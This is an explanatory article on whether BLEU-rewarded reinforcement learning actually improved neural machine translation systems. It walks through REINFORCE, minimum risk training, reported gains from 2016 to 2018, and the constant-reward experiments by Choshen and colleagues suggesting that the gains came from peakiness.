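# Whether reinforcement learning gains in neural machine translation came from the reward

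## How a translation system is trained on its own score

A neural machine translation system is a single neural network trained on sentences paired with human translations. It ordinarily learns by imitation, with training raising the probability it gives to the human translation. From about 2016, several research groups added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own translations, a program scores each one, and training makes a translation more probable in proportion to its score. The score was usually BLEU, the standard automatic measure of translation quality at the time. Most groups reported small BLEU gains on unseen text afterwards.

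Researchers disagree about whether the scores caused the improvement. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that BLEU rose just as much when every translation received the same reward. They suspected that training had only raised the probability of outputs that were already likely. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, responded with experiments in which the reward clearly mattered. Those translation systems are now outdated, but the question is still relevant because some large language models have since improved under random rewards. The argument depends on how these training methods change a model's probabilities, which an example with three words can mostly explain.

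### From probabilities to a translation

A translation model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, gives 8,000 to 32,000 pieces as a common size, and the system of Choshen and colleagues had 30,715. The model reads the source sentence x and then outputs the translation y one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary, taking into account the source sentence and the tokens it has already produced. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

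pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities at each step add up to one, so no token can gain without others losing. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Supervised training needs many sentence pairs, each made up of a source sentence and a human translation, called the reference translation. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used about 159,000 German–English pairs from one collection and 3.9 million from another. At every position, the model receives the source sentence and the reference up to that point, and training raises the log-probability of the reference's next token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. The result of this stage is called the pretrained model.

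Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, raised two objections to this procedure that became standard reasons for trying reinforcement learning. First, the model only continues human-written sentences during training, but in use it has to continue its own output, so its mistakes accumulate. They called this exposure bias. Second, training grades single words, while the final evaluation grades whole translations with a measure such as BLEU.

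A pretrained model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure has to turn them into one translation. The simplest is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. It can miss the most probable sentence, as Jurafsky and Martin show with a made-up example. The vocabulary is "yes", "ok" and an end marker, and at the first step "yes" has probability 0.5, "ok" 0.4 and the end marker 0.1. Greedy decoding takes "yes". Another "yes" is then the most probable next token, at 0.4, so "yes yes" has probability 0.20. But after "ok", a second "ok" has probability 0.7, so "ok ok" is more probable, at 0.28.

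Beam search guards against this by keeping several partial translations at each step. With a beam width of 2, it keeps both "yes" and "ok" after the first step, compares all their extensions at the second, and returns "ok ok". Translation systems generally use widths between 5 and 10. Each additional token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, which favours short translations, so systems often divide the log-probability by the length. According to Ranzato and colleagues, beam search typically adds one or two BLEU points over greedy decoding, without retraining. This improvement is a useful yardstick for any gain from reinforcement learning.

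It is also possible to draw each token at random according to its probability. Nobody would ship translations made this way, but reinforcement learning depends on it, since a model that always produced the same output could never find out that another one scores better. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the drawing is. It is a number τ that divides the raw scores before the softmax:

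pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Suppose a model translating the German word "Haus" gives "house" a probability of 0.5, "home" 0.3 and "building" 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, but the order of the tokens never changes, so greedy decoding returns the same translation at any temperature. Beam search can return a different one, because it compares products of probabilities over several steps, and sharpening can change which product is largest.

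### What BLEU measures

In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed to judge a machine translation by the short word sequences that it shares with one or more human translations. Take the reference "the cat is on the mat" and the output "the cat is on a mat". Five of the output's six words occur in the reference. So do three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four fractions, multiplied by a penalty BP for outputs that are too short:

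BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Both are 6, so the penalty is 1, and the score is (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4), or about 0.54. Most papers multiply the score by 100 and would report 54. One wrong article lowers the score by nearly half. A word also counts only as often as it appears in the reference, so an output that repeats "the" seven times gets credit for two of its seven words, because the reference contains "the" twice.

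If the model instead writes "the cat sat on the mat", five of the six words still match, but no sequence of four does, and the whole score drops to zero. This did not worry Papineni and colleagues because they added up the counts over an entire test set, where a zero is very rare. They warned that scores on single sentences often differ from human judgment. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each sentence, so researchers smooth the counts to prevent a lack of matches at one length from making the whole score zero, but the reward remains rough. It also fails to recognize paraphrases. If the references all read "economy of East Asia", a model that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower on the longer sequences.

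Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same system outputs under several common ways of splitting text into words and found differences of up to 1.8 BLEU points, about 1.0 on average. A half-point gain therefore means little unless the same program scored both systems on the same text. BLEU has since lost its central place in evaluation. Jurafsky and Martin present it as an alternative to chrF, which compares characters, and describe newer measures that learn from human ratings. BLEU is still used as a reward, and Filipek (2025), in *TensorBLEU*, built a faster version for that purpose.

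BLEU is hard to train on directly because it has no useful gradient. Training a neural network involves computing the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, and adjusting the parameters accordingly. A tiny change in a parameter shifts the probabilities slightly, but the decoder usually still picks the same tokens, so BLEU doesn't change. Occasionally the decoder picks a different token and BLEU jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it provides no direction for adjusting the parameters.

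### Maximising the expected reward

The way round this is to stop asking for the BLEU of one output and ask for the average BLEU of the outputs the model would produce if it drew them at random. With r(y) for the reward of translation y and θ for the model's parameters, the objective is to maximise

R(θ) = Σ P(y | x) × r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible translations. The rewards are as jumpy as before, but the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and so does R.

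*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the objective with a small example, stated in losses and given here with the signs reversed. A sentence has three possible translations, with rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.50. A model with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 reaches 0.71, and one with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 reaches 0.83. The step from 0.50 to 0.71 puts the candidates in the right order. The step from 0.71 to 0.83 keeps that order and raises the probability of the best candidate, so the most probable translation stays the same. Even when the objective works as intended, part of the improvement in expected reward can come from the model becoming more confident in a translation it already preferred.

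No computer can sum over all possible translations, because there are far too many. But the gradient of R can take a more convenient form. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and substituting this into the sum gives

∇R(θ) = Σ P(y | x) × r(y) × ∇ log P(y | x)

This is again an average over the model's own outputs, so one can estimate it by drawing a translation y and computing r(y) × ∇ log P(y | x). The update is then

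θ ← θ + η × r(y) × ∇ log P(y | x)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is the basic form of REINFORCE, a family of rules that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for neural networks in general. Williams proved that with a single learning rate the average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward. The rule never differentiates the reward, which enters only as a number, and that number could come from BLEU, from a human rater or from anywhere else.

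In the formula given by Ranzato and colleagues, without a baseline, the update at one step raises the drawn token's raw score by η × r × (1 − p) and lowers every other token's raw score by η × r × p. Here η is the learning rate, r is the reward, and p is the current probability of the token whose score is changing.

In the earlier "Haus" example, the model gives "house" a probability of 0.5, "home" 0.3 and "building" 0.2. Suppose the reference translation has "home", and the finished sentence gets a reward of 0.8 with "home", 0.4 with "house" and 0.2 with "building". The model draws "home", and the learning rate is 1, much larger than in practice, to make the effect visible.

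- The score of "home" rises by 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56.
- The score of "house" falls by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.
- The score of "building" falls by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

Passing the new scores through the softmax gives "home" a probability of 0.510, "house" 0.325 and "building" 0.165, so a single update has made the better word the most probable.

That draw was lucky, however. Half the time the model draws "house", whose reward is 0.4, and the same arithmetic raises "house" from 0.5 to 0.575 and lowers "home" from 0.3 to 0.251. This update strengthens the worse word because a BLEU reward is never negative and any positive reward pushes the drawn token up. The update favors the better word only on average over many draws. Weighting each draw by its probability, the score of "home" changes by +0.096, that of "house" by −0.04 and that of "building" by −0.056. "Home" rises on average because its score gains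 more each time it is drawn, even though it is drawn less often than "house".

Williams's theorem concerns the average over many samples, and training may not draw enough of them to approach that average. Choshen and colleagues report that each update usually uses between 1 and 20 samples. They also note that training rarely samples from the same distribution more than a handful of times, because every source sentence and every partial translation has its own. Updates made in one context do carry over to others, since all contexts share the same parameters, but only a few of the samples come from any particular context.

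### Baseline and minimum risk training

Two variations on the basic rule come up throughout the dispute. The first subtracts a baseline b from the reward:

θ ← θ + η × (r(y) − b) × ∇ log P(y | x)

Williams's original rule included this term, and his theorem holds for any baseline that does not depend on the drawn output. In practice b is usually a running average of past rewards. The expected reward in the "Haus" example is 0.48. With that as the baseline, drawing "house" counts as 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08, so the update lowers the probability of "house".

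Minimum risk training, which Shen and colleagues brought into neural translation, draws a set S of several translations of the same sentence and maximises the expected reward within that set:

R̃(θ) = Σ Q(y) × r(y), with Q(y) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

Both sums run over S only, and α controls how sharp the distribution Q is.

### Three measures of peakiness

Since the suspicion is that models merely become more certain, both sides need a way to measure certainty. Their word for it is peakiness: how much of the probability sits on the few most likely tokens. Choshen and colleagues measure it by the probability of the top token, by the combined probability of the top ten, and by the entropy,

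H = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

which is high when the probability is spread out and zero when one token has all of it. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report the first two.

In a vocabulary of twenty tokens, a flat distribution gives each token a probability of 0.05. A peaked distribution might give one token 0.81 and the other nineteen 0.01 each.

| Measure | Flat | Peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Top token | 0.05 | 0.81 |
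| Top ten tokens | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | 3.00 | 1.05 |

An entropy of 3.00 corresponds to an even choice among twenty tokens, and one of 1.05 to an even choice among roughly three. The top token's share has grown sixteenfold here, while the top ten's has less than doubled, so how large the change appears depends on which measure a paper reports. None of these measures depends on whether the favoured token is a good translation.

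In the "Haus" example, the model was most likely to draw "house", the worse word. Drawing it raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.575, making the distribution peakier around that word. When the model drew "home", the larger reward made the better word the most probable. Real training mixes millions of such updates, and a BLEU score taken at the end cannot separate their effects, so a rise in BLEU does not show whether the information in the reward caused it.

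## The gains reported between 2016 and 2018

The experiments behind the dispute used recurrent networks, convolutional networks and early Transformers, and newer systems have long since overtaken them. The first two papers appeared as preprints in late 2015 and at conferences the following year. Ranzato and colleagues used a gradual schedule called MIXER. Their network first learned from human translations for 25 passes over the data. Training then switched to REINFORCE, with BLEU as the reward, for the last three tokens of each sentence, while the rest stayed supervised. After five more passes, REINFORCE covered the last six tokens, and so on until it covered the whole sentence. Shen and colleagues used minimum risk training with 100 sampled translations per sentence.

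Later papers used larger systems. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) refined Google's new translation model with reinforcement learning. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) compared several ways of training on whole sentences and got its best results with a form of minimum risk training. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) varied the components of REINFORCE one at a time on Transformers.

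| Paper | Languages | BLEU before | BLEU after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | German–English | 17.74 | 20.73 | +2.99 |
| Shen and colleagues | Chinese–English | 33.73 | 40.93 | +7.20 |
| Shen and colleagues | English–French | 29.88 | 31.30 | +1.42 |
| Shen and colleagues | English–German | 16.45 | 18.02 | +1.57 |
| Wu and colleagues (Google) | English–French | 38.95 | 39.92 | +0.97 |
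| Wu and colleagues (Google) | English–German | 24.67 | 24.60 | −0.07 |
| Edunov and colleagues, small network | German–English | 23.93 | 26.68 | +2.75 |
| Edunov and colleagues, strong network | German–English | 32.23 | 32.84 | +0.61 |
| Edunov and colleagues, strong network | English–French | 40.58 | 40.95 | +0.37 |
| Wu and colleagues (2018) | English–German | 27.02 | 27.48 | +0.46 |
| Wu and colleagues (2018) | English–Chinese | 34.12 | 34.63 | +0.51 |
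| Wu and colleagues (2018) | Chinese–English | 24.29 | 25.04 | +0.75 |

The Chinese–English gain of 7.20 is the largest across five test sets; the other four are between 5.2 and 7.1. The Google figures are averages over eight models, and the 2018 figures are averages over at least five runs.

### Weak and strong starting models

Models that started with higher scores mostly gained less. On the 2014 English–French news test, a model starting at 29.88 gained 1.42 points, one starting at 38.95 gained 0.97, and one starting at 40.58 gained 0.37. These results come from three papers that used different amounts of training data, so the trend is only suggestive. Edunov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying the same method to two networks on the same collection of German–English talks. The single-layer recurrent network gained 2.75 points, and the much stronger convolutional network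 gained 0.61.

The 7-point gain also started from a weak model. On the Chinese–English validation set, Shen and colleagues' supervised network scored 30.70, while Moses, an older phrase-based system, scored 32.74. Shen and colleagues suggested that Chinese gained so much more than French or German because the Chinese test sets had four reference translations per sentence instead of one, and because Chinese is more distant from English.

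For the strong networks, the gains were about as large as those from ordinary improvements to supervised training. Label smoothing, which changes the supervised loss so that the model reserves a little probability for every token in the vocabulary, raised the convolutional network of Edunov and colleagues from 31.78 to 32.23, a gain of 0.45 without any reward. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that reinforcement learning had helped in isolated experiments but that stronger baselines were difficult to improve on. This conclusion is slightly harsher than the 2018 results support. When Wu and colleagues added millions of untranslated sentences in both languages to the supervised training, their Chinese–English model reached 26.13, and reinforcement learning still raised it to 26.73.

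### Gains that better decoding could also supply

MIXER's gain of 2.99 points is for greedy decoding. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) tested both greedy decoding and beam search on the same German–English talks. REINFORCE raised the model's score from 19.33 to 20.92 with greedy decoding but lowered it from 21.46 to 21.35 with beam search. Uniform sharpening can't explain the greedy gain, because it leaves the top token at every step unchanged. REINFORCE must have changed which token ranked first at some steps, but the resulting model scored no higher than the supervised model already did with beam search.

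The same paper also describes a version whose gain persisted under beam search. It used a second network, called a critic, which was given the reference translation during training and estimated how much reward each possible next token would bring. When REINFORCE used these estimates as its baseline, the beam search score rose to 22.58, 1.1 points above the supervised model.

In Google's results, too, the gains from reinforcement learning overlapped with those from better decoding. Google's decoder corrected beam search's preference for short outputs and penalised translations that left parts of the source sentence uncovered. On the English–French development set, these two corrections raised the supervised model's score from 30.3 to 31.4, but raised the score of the model refined with reinforcement learning only from 32.0 to 32.2. Reinforcement learning therefore added 1.7 points with plain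 beam search and 0.8 with the tuned decoder. The Google team thought the refined model had already learned not to omit or repeat material, because both lower the reward. Better decoding might also have produced some of the 2.75 points that Edunov and colleagues gained with their small network, since they decoded it without correcting for length.

### What human raters saw

Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of Google's English-to-French ensemble from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters did not score its translations higher. The raters, who were fluent in both languages, scored translations of 500 English sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. The ensemble, in which eight models choose each token jointly, averaged 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it. Human translations averaged 4.82, so there was still room to improve. The Google team offered three possible explanations: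 500 sentences may be too few, a difference of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. The team then left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

Shen and colleagues' raters did prefer the translations from minimum risk training. Two people compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred the minimum risk version in 54% of cases and the supervised version in 22%, and the other preferred them in 53% and 25%. The BLEU gain was also much larger than Google's, at five to seven points on the Chinese test sets compared with less than one. The raters' preference is good evidence that the translations improved, but it doesn't show which part of the training improved them. The other three papers in the table relied on automatic scores alone.

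### Keeping the training stable

Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from an untrained network, so MIXER starts from a supervised model and gradually shifts to REINFORCE. Even when starting from a supervised model, most groups kept some supervised training. Edunov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both gave the supervised loss a weight of 0.3 and the reward-based loss a weight of 0.7. Without the supervised loss, the gain on German–English fell from 0.64 to 0.24 in a run with five candidates per sentence, and the three gains from 2018 fell to 0.21, 0.35 and 0.43. Much of the gain these papers credit to reinforcement learning therefore depended on continued training on human translations.

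Bahdanau and colleagues mixed in the supervised loss for a reason that bears on the later dispute. In their preliminary experiments, training on the critic's estimates alone could lead to "early determinization of the policy", in which the model became nearly certain of its choices too soon and the gradients then vanished. In a related result, Edunov and colleagues found that minimum risk training added 0.64 points to a model trained with label smoothing, but only 0.33 to one trained without it. They believed that label smoothing helped because it left the distributions less sharp.

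The groups disagreed about whether candidate translations should come from beam search or random sampling. Edunov and colleagues got better results from beam search, regardless of the number of candidates, while Wu and colleagues found that sampling beat beam search by 0.16 to 0.28 points. The results may conflict because the two training methods use candidates differently. Minimum risk training compares several candidates with one another, whereas REINFORCE, as Wu and colleagues used it, raises the probability of every candidate it is given, and beam search supplies only candidates to which the model already assigns high probability.

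The minimum risk training of Shen and colleagues was also sensitive to the sharpness setting α. A value of 0.005 worked well, while 0.1 made BLEU drop dramatically and 0.0001 also gave lower scores. Shen and colleagues included the human translation among the candidates, which Edunov and colleagues found could destabilise training, because the model learned to give low probability to nearly everything and only a slightly higher probability to the reference. Learning rates in the reinforcement stage were low, at 0.0001 for the Transformers and 0.00003 for the small recurrent network.

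A learned baseline, which predicts the reward from the model's internal state, made almost no difference in the 2018 study. The English–German score was 27.23 without it and 27.25 with it, and scores for the other two language pairs changed just as little. Wu and colleagues suspected that the model's probability was so concentrated that a single sample represented the whole distribution well. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that positive rewards alone produced the gain, because the gain remained after the baseline had removed most of the reward shared by all outputs.

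Some of these difficulties persist in translators built on large language models. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, reports that low entropy after supervised tuning makes reinforcement learning hard to optimise. Its developers began with rewards based on BLEU and a variant of chrF, and later replaced BLEU with a learned quality measure. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its supervised version, which has much the same purpose as mixing in the supervised loss.

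### The missing control

None of the papers in the table reports a run with a constant or random reward. Edunov and colleagues report a result labelled "Random", but only the choice between the supervised loss and the reward-based loss for each sentence was random, and the reward was still BLEU. Several other experiments provide indirect evidence about whether the gains came from the reward.

The MIXER paper includes a comparison method called Data as Demonstrator. During training, it sometimes feeds the model its own previous token instead of the human translator's, but the target is always the next token of the reference. This addresses exposure bias without computing BLEU. The method reached 20.12 BLEU, so 2.38 of the 2.99 points MIXER gained were available without a reward. In summarisation, however, it did worse than ordinary supervised training, while MIXER did clearly better.

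Wu and colleagues came closer to removing the information from the reward, although their aim was to use Chinese sentences that had no human translation. Their supervised model translated each sentence by beam search, and the BLEU reward used this output as the reference, so the reward could only measure how close a sample came to what the model already preferred. The score rose from 24.29 to 25.22, a slightly larger gain than with human references. But the training also included new source text and a supervised loss on the same machine translations. Self-training, which added these machine translations to the human ones and used no reward, reached 25.31.

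The learning curves of Bahdanau and colleagues are also hard to explain by reward maximisation alone. REINFORCE improved BLEU on the validation set, but progress slowed or reversed on the training set, where the model receives its rewards. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted this as regularisation, because training the model on its own outputs kept it from fitting the training sentences too closely.

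The best early evidence that the content of the reward mattered comes from Shen and colleagues, who kept the method the same and tried different rewards. On the Chinese–English validation set, the supervised model had a BLEU score of 30.48, and training on BLEU raised it to 36.71. Training on a reward based on translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, left BLEU at 30.14 but improved the edit rate from 60.85 to 53.83. If minimum risk training had only made the model more certain of its existing preferences, the choice of reward should have made much less difference. However, the starting model was weak, and nobody repeated the comparison on one of the strong models in the table.

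*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) tested a reward that happened to be close to noise. Users of the shopping site eBay had given star ratings to Spanish translations of product titles. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). Training on the users' ratings brought no significant improvement, but a more informative reward, based on what people searched for and clicked on, raised BLEU. Choshen and colleagues raised BLEU with a constant reward, but their models sampled their own translations, while this one learned from a fixed record of another system's.

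## The case that the reward did little

In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, Choshen and colleagues ran the control that earlier papers had left out. They fine-tuned the same German–English model once with a BLEU-based reward and once with a reward of 1 for every output. BLEU rose by 0.42 points with the BLEU reward and by 0.41 with the constant one.

By then, some researchers had doubts. *RL in NMT*, a Heidelberg University blog post about the 2018 study by Wu and colleagues, described the gains over well-tuned systems as marginal. The author also asked why reinforcement learning should help when reference translations are available, and answered that it repairs known faults of supervised training, such as exposure bias. Choshen and colleagues proposed instead that training might only sharpen preferences the model already had.

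### Why training might sharpen the model

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. A pretrained translation model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, and training draws only a few samples from each distribution, so nearly all the samples are tokens that were already likely. A token with a probability of 0.01 has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 draws. If that token is the right word, training will probably never reward it.

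Because a BLEU reward never lowers the probability of a sampled token, Choshen and colleagues expected the likeliest tokens to gain probability early in training, even when a less likely token was better. They called this the peakiness effect. With enough steps, the better token should eventually be sampled and become the most likely, but they suspected that real training stops long before that. The argument is informal, because under a constant reward the frequent small pushes to likely tokens and the rare large pushes to unlikely ones cancel out on average. They tested it on a full translation system and a much simpler model.

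### The German–English experiment

The translation system was a Transformer with six layers for reading the German sentence, six for writing the English one, and a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. Supervised training on the German–English data from the 2015 WMT translation competition took about seven days on four GPUs. Reinforcement learning on sentences from the same data then took about another seven days.

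The reward followed a design that Yang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017). At each position, the model draws one token and then completes the sentence 20 times by random sampling. The token's reward is the average BLEU score of the 20 completions, each measured against the reference translation. For example, if the translation so far reads "the cat", the model draws "is", and the 20 completions of "the cat is" score 0.4 on average, then "is" receives a reward of 0.4. Each token therefore gets its own reward, whereas the simplest version of REINFORCE gives every token in a sentence the same one. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a translation of 25 tokens requires nearly 500 completions.

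Yang and colleagues mostly combined the BLEU reward with a second network that learned to tell human translations from machine translations. With BLEU alone, their Transformer gained 0.19 points on English–German and 0.34 on Chinese–English. The gain of about 0.4 that Choshen and colleagues found is therefore normal for this method and did not come from running it badly.

Each training pass covered 5,000 sentences. Training stopped once BLEU on a separate development set had not risen for ten passes, which the researchers estimate happens after about 30 passes, or roughly 150,000 sentences. They then scored the models on the 2014 WMT news test.

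| Reward | BLEU | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 30.31 | |
| Expected BLEU | 30.73 | +0.42 |
| Constant reward of 1 | 30.72 | +0.41 |
| Several other rewards | 30.73 to 30.84 | +0.42 to +0.53 |

A constant reward is a good control because it removes the part of the reward that the model is supposed to learn from. Any BLEU reward is the sum of an average, which pushes up every sampled token equally, and a deviation from that average, which carries the information about quality. A constant reward keeps only the equal push, and it needs no completions or reference translations. In this experiment, removing the deviations lowered the score by 0.01 BLEU.

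The two rewards also differ in size, since a model with a BLEU of 30 usually receives rewards well below 1. This probably matters little, because Choshen and colleagues used Adam. This optimiser divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so multiplying all the rewards by three hardly changes the steps.

The scores for the "several other rewards" come from a footnote that does not name the rewards. If they were different measures of translation quality, their similar scores are further evidence that the choice of measure made little difference. That conclusion fits poorly with the experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which replacing BLEU with an edit-based reward removed the entire BLEU gain, but that experiment used minimum risk training and a much weaker model.

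Training with the BLEU reward also made the model's next-token distribution peakier. Choshen and colleagues measured the distribution's entropy in 1,000 contexts, each a source sentence with a partial translation. The average was 3.45 before reinforcement learning and 2.82 afterwards, in a separate sample of contexts. If the researchers used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from an even choice among about 31 tokens to one among about 17. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.2 even if the entropies varied as widely as the vocabulary permits. The researchers considered the drop modest and took it as a sign that training had not converged.

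### A model that predicts one token

A full translation system has too many moving parts to show where the peakiness comes from, so Choshen and colleagues also built the simplest model that could display it. It has no source sentence and no network, only a softmax over one adjustable score for each token in the vocabulary. To make the starting point realistic, they took 1,000 sets of scores from their pretrained Transformer as it translated real sentences. They then trained the scores directly with REINFORCE under two different rewards:

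- An informative reward gave 2 to a designated target token, 1 to any of the ten tokens that started with the highest scores, and 0 to everything else. This imitates a pretrained model that is decent but not yet right.
- A constant reward gave 1 to every token.

The researchers took one training step with the constant reward from each of 10,000 starting distributions. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85. The step was far more likely to raise the probability of the top token than to lower it, and the same was true of the combined probability of the top ten tokens. The constant reward contained no information, so the sharpening cannot have come from it.

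With the informative reward, the model's output distribution became much more peaked. Its entropy dropped from 3 to about 0.001 within 100,000 steps, so the model produced the same token almost every time. The peaking appeared within a few hundred steps, usually before any other change became noticeable.

The constant-reward result is more useful, because the informative reward would make the model peakier even if REINFORCE worked perfectly. The expected reward is highest when the target token has all the probability, which means zero entropy. Moving probability from the rest of the vocabulary into the initial top ten also increases the reward. Very low entropy is a sign of failure only if the probability has ended up on the wrong token. That happened in many of the runs, because the target usually became the top token only if it had started in second place.

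The simulation also differs from real training in ways that could exaggerate the sharpening. It used a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual rate in translation, because no smaller rate improved the expected reward. Under the informative reward, it also updated the same distribution tens of thousands of times, far more often than happens in translation. However, updates in a translation system carry over between contexts, so small changes can add up. The simulation shows that sharpening can happen without information in the reward, but it does not show how much happens in a real system.

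### Four reasons for blaming artefacts

Choshen and colleagues gave four reasons for believing that the improvement in their translation experiments came from side effects of training such as peakiness:

- When they subtracted a constant from the reward so that it averaged zero, the model stopped learning, although REINFORCE generally learns faster with such rewards.
- The model was peakier after training, and earlier research had led them to expect higher BLEU from peakier models.
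- A constant reward produced nearly the same BLEU gain as the BLEU reward.
- In the simulations, training did not converge to the best solution except in the easiest cases.

The main evidence is that the gain survived when the reward was constant and so held no information about translation quality. Subtracting the average reward removes the equal push and leaves only the deviations, and the gain then disappeared. Both results are what one would expect if the equal push were responsible.

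The expectation that peakier models get higher BLEU has much weaker support. It rests on *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018), a study of text generators trained against a second network that tries to recognise machine-written text. Many papers had reported that these generators wrote better sentences than ordinary language models. Caccia and colleagues showed that an ordinary language model could outperform them when its temperature was lowered. In one test, they scored sentences by how improbable they were under a known source, so lower scores were better. The ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1 and 5.50 at 0.4, while published results for four of the rival generators ranged from 6.91 to 8.74.

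Caccia and colleagues scored random samples, which improve at a lower temperature because odd words become rarer. Greedy decoding of a translation is equivalent to sampling at a temperature near zero, so it has most of that benefit before reinforcement learning begins. Sharpening could still help beam search, but their study did not test ordinary beam search or translation. They also warned that their quality measures ignored variety, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence.

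The simulations did not converge, which shows that REINFORCE is slow. A normal training run will therefore not get the full benefit of a reward, but a gain of 0.4 BLEU does not require anything close to convergence. A reward might produce that gain by slightly improving the choice between two leading candidates in a small share of contexts.

In their discussion, Choshen and colleagues wrote that gains from reinforcement learning probably come either from adjusting the model's most probable tokens or from effects unrelated to the reward. The reward could well guide the adjustment of the top tokens, and they objected only that reranking several translations from the pretrained model would achieve the same result more easily. On this reading, the reward contributes to the gains, but less than its advocates had hoped.

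### How strongly they put it

The strength of the claim varies within the paper. In the introduction, Choshen and colleagues wrote that the gains in the literature "likely stem" from effects such as peakiness. Right after the constant-reward result, they wrote more cautiously that a BLEU improvement "may partially result from reward-independent factors". The abstract also uses "may". The experiment supports the cautious version, since it tested one system and did not establish how much each factor contributed to the gain.

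Three of the four authors returned to the subject in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022). They repeated that the gains "may be due to effects unrelated to the training signal", but now proposed a fixable reason why REINFORCE and minimum risk training struggle, which is that a translation model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. They tried to make learning easier by reducing that number. This approach assumes that a reward can teach a translation model something under better conditions.

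Libovický (2020) drew broader conclusions from the paper in *Machine Translation Weekly 25*, a January 2020 blog post. Libovický's impression was that the fashion for reinforcement learning in translation had by then "kind of died out". Libovický wrote that the improvements were small and might have a different cause, namely that training made the output distribution peakier and so reinforced the good decisions of a model that was already good enough, "which presumably helps in beam search". This explanation had the same gap as the original argument, because nobody had yet shown that this kind of sharpening raises BLEU under beam search.

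Libovický had previously blamed the measures of translation quality, because judging a single sentence is difficult and the better methods were too slow to run on millions of training sentences. The new results suggested to Libovický that even a good, fast measure "probably would not help much". That would follow if training generally made no use of the information in its reward, which would also be bad news for anyone hoping to train translation systems on human preferences. Kiegeland and Kreutzer later called this prospect "quite dire", because models would be limited to what they had learned in supervised training. But one experiment in which BLEU had little to add is weak evidence for a conclusion about all rewards.

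### What a gain of 0.4 points can support

Choshen and colleagues described the improvement as "very stable across metrics, trials and pretrained models", but gave neither standard deviations nor the number of trials. Kiegeland and Kreutzer later ran each configuration three times, and found standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.14 BLEU when they trained on the kind of text the model had already been trained on. If the noise was similar in the earlier experiments, a rise of 0.42 is probably repeatable.

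The near-perfect match between the two rewards is less secure. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14. An observed gap of 0.01 is then compatible with a true advantage of almost 0.3 points for the BLEU reward, which would be most of the gain, or with a small advantage for the constant reward. Averages over several runs would narrow this range, and the researchers' claim of stability suggests they had the data to compute them.

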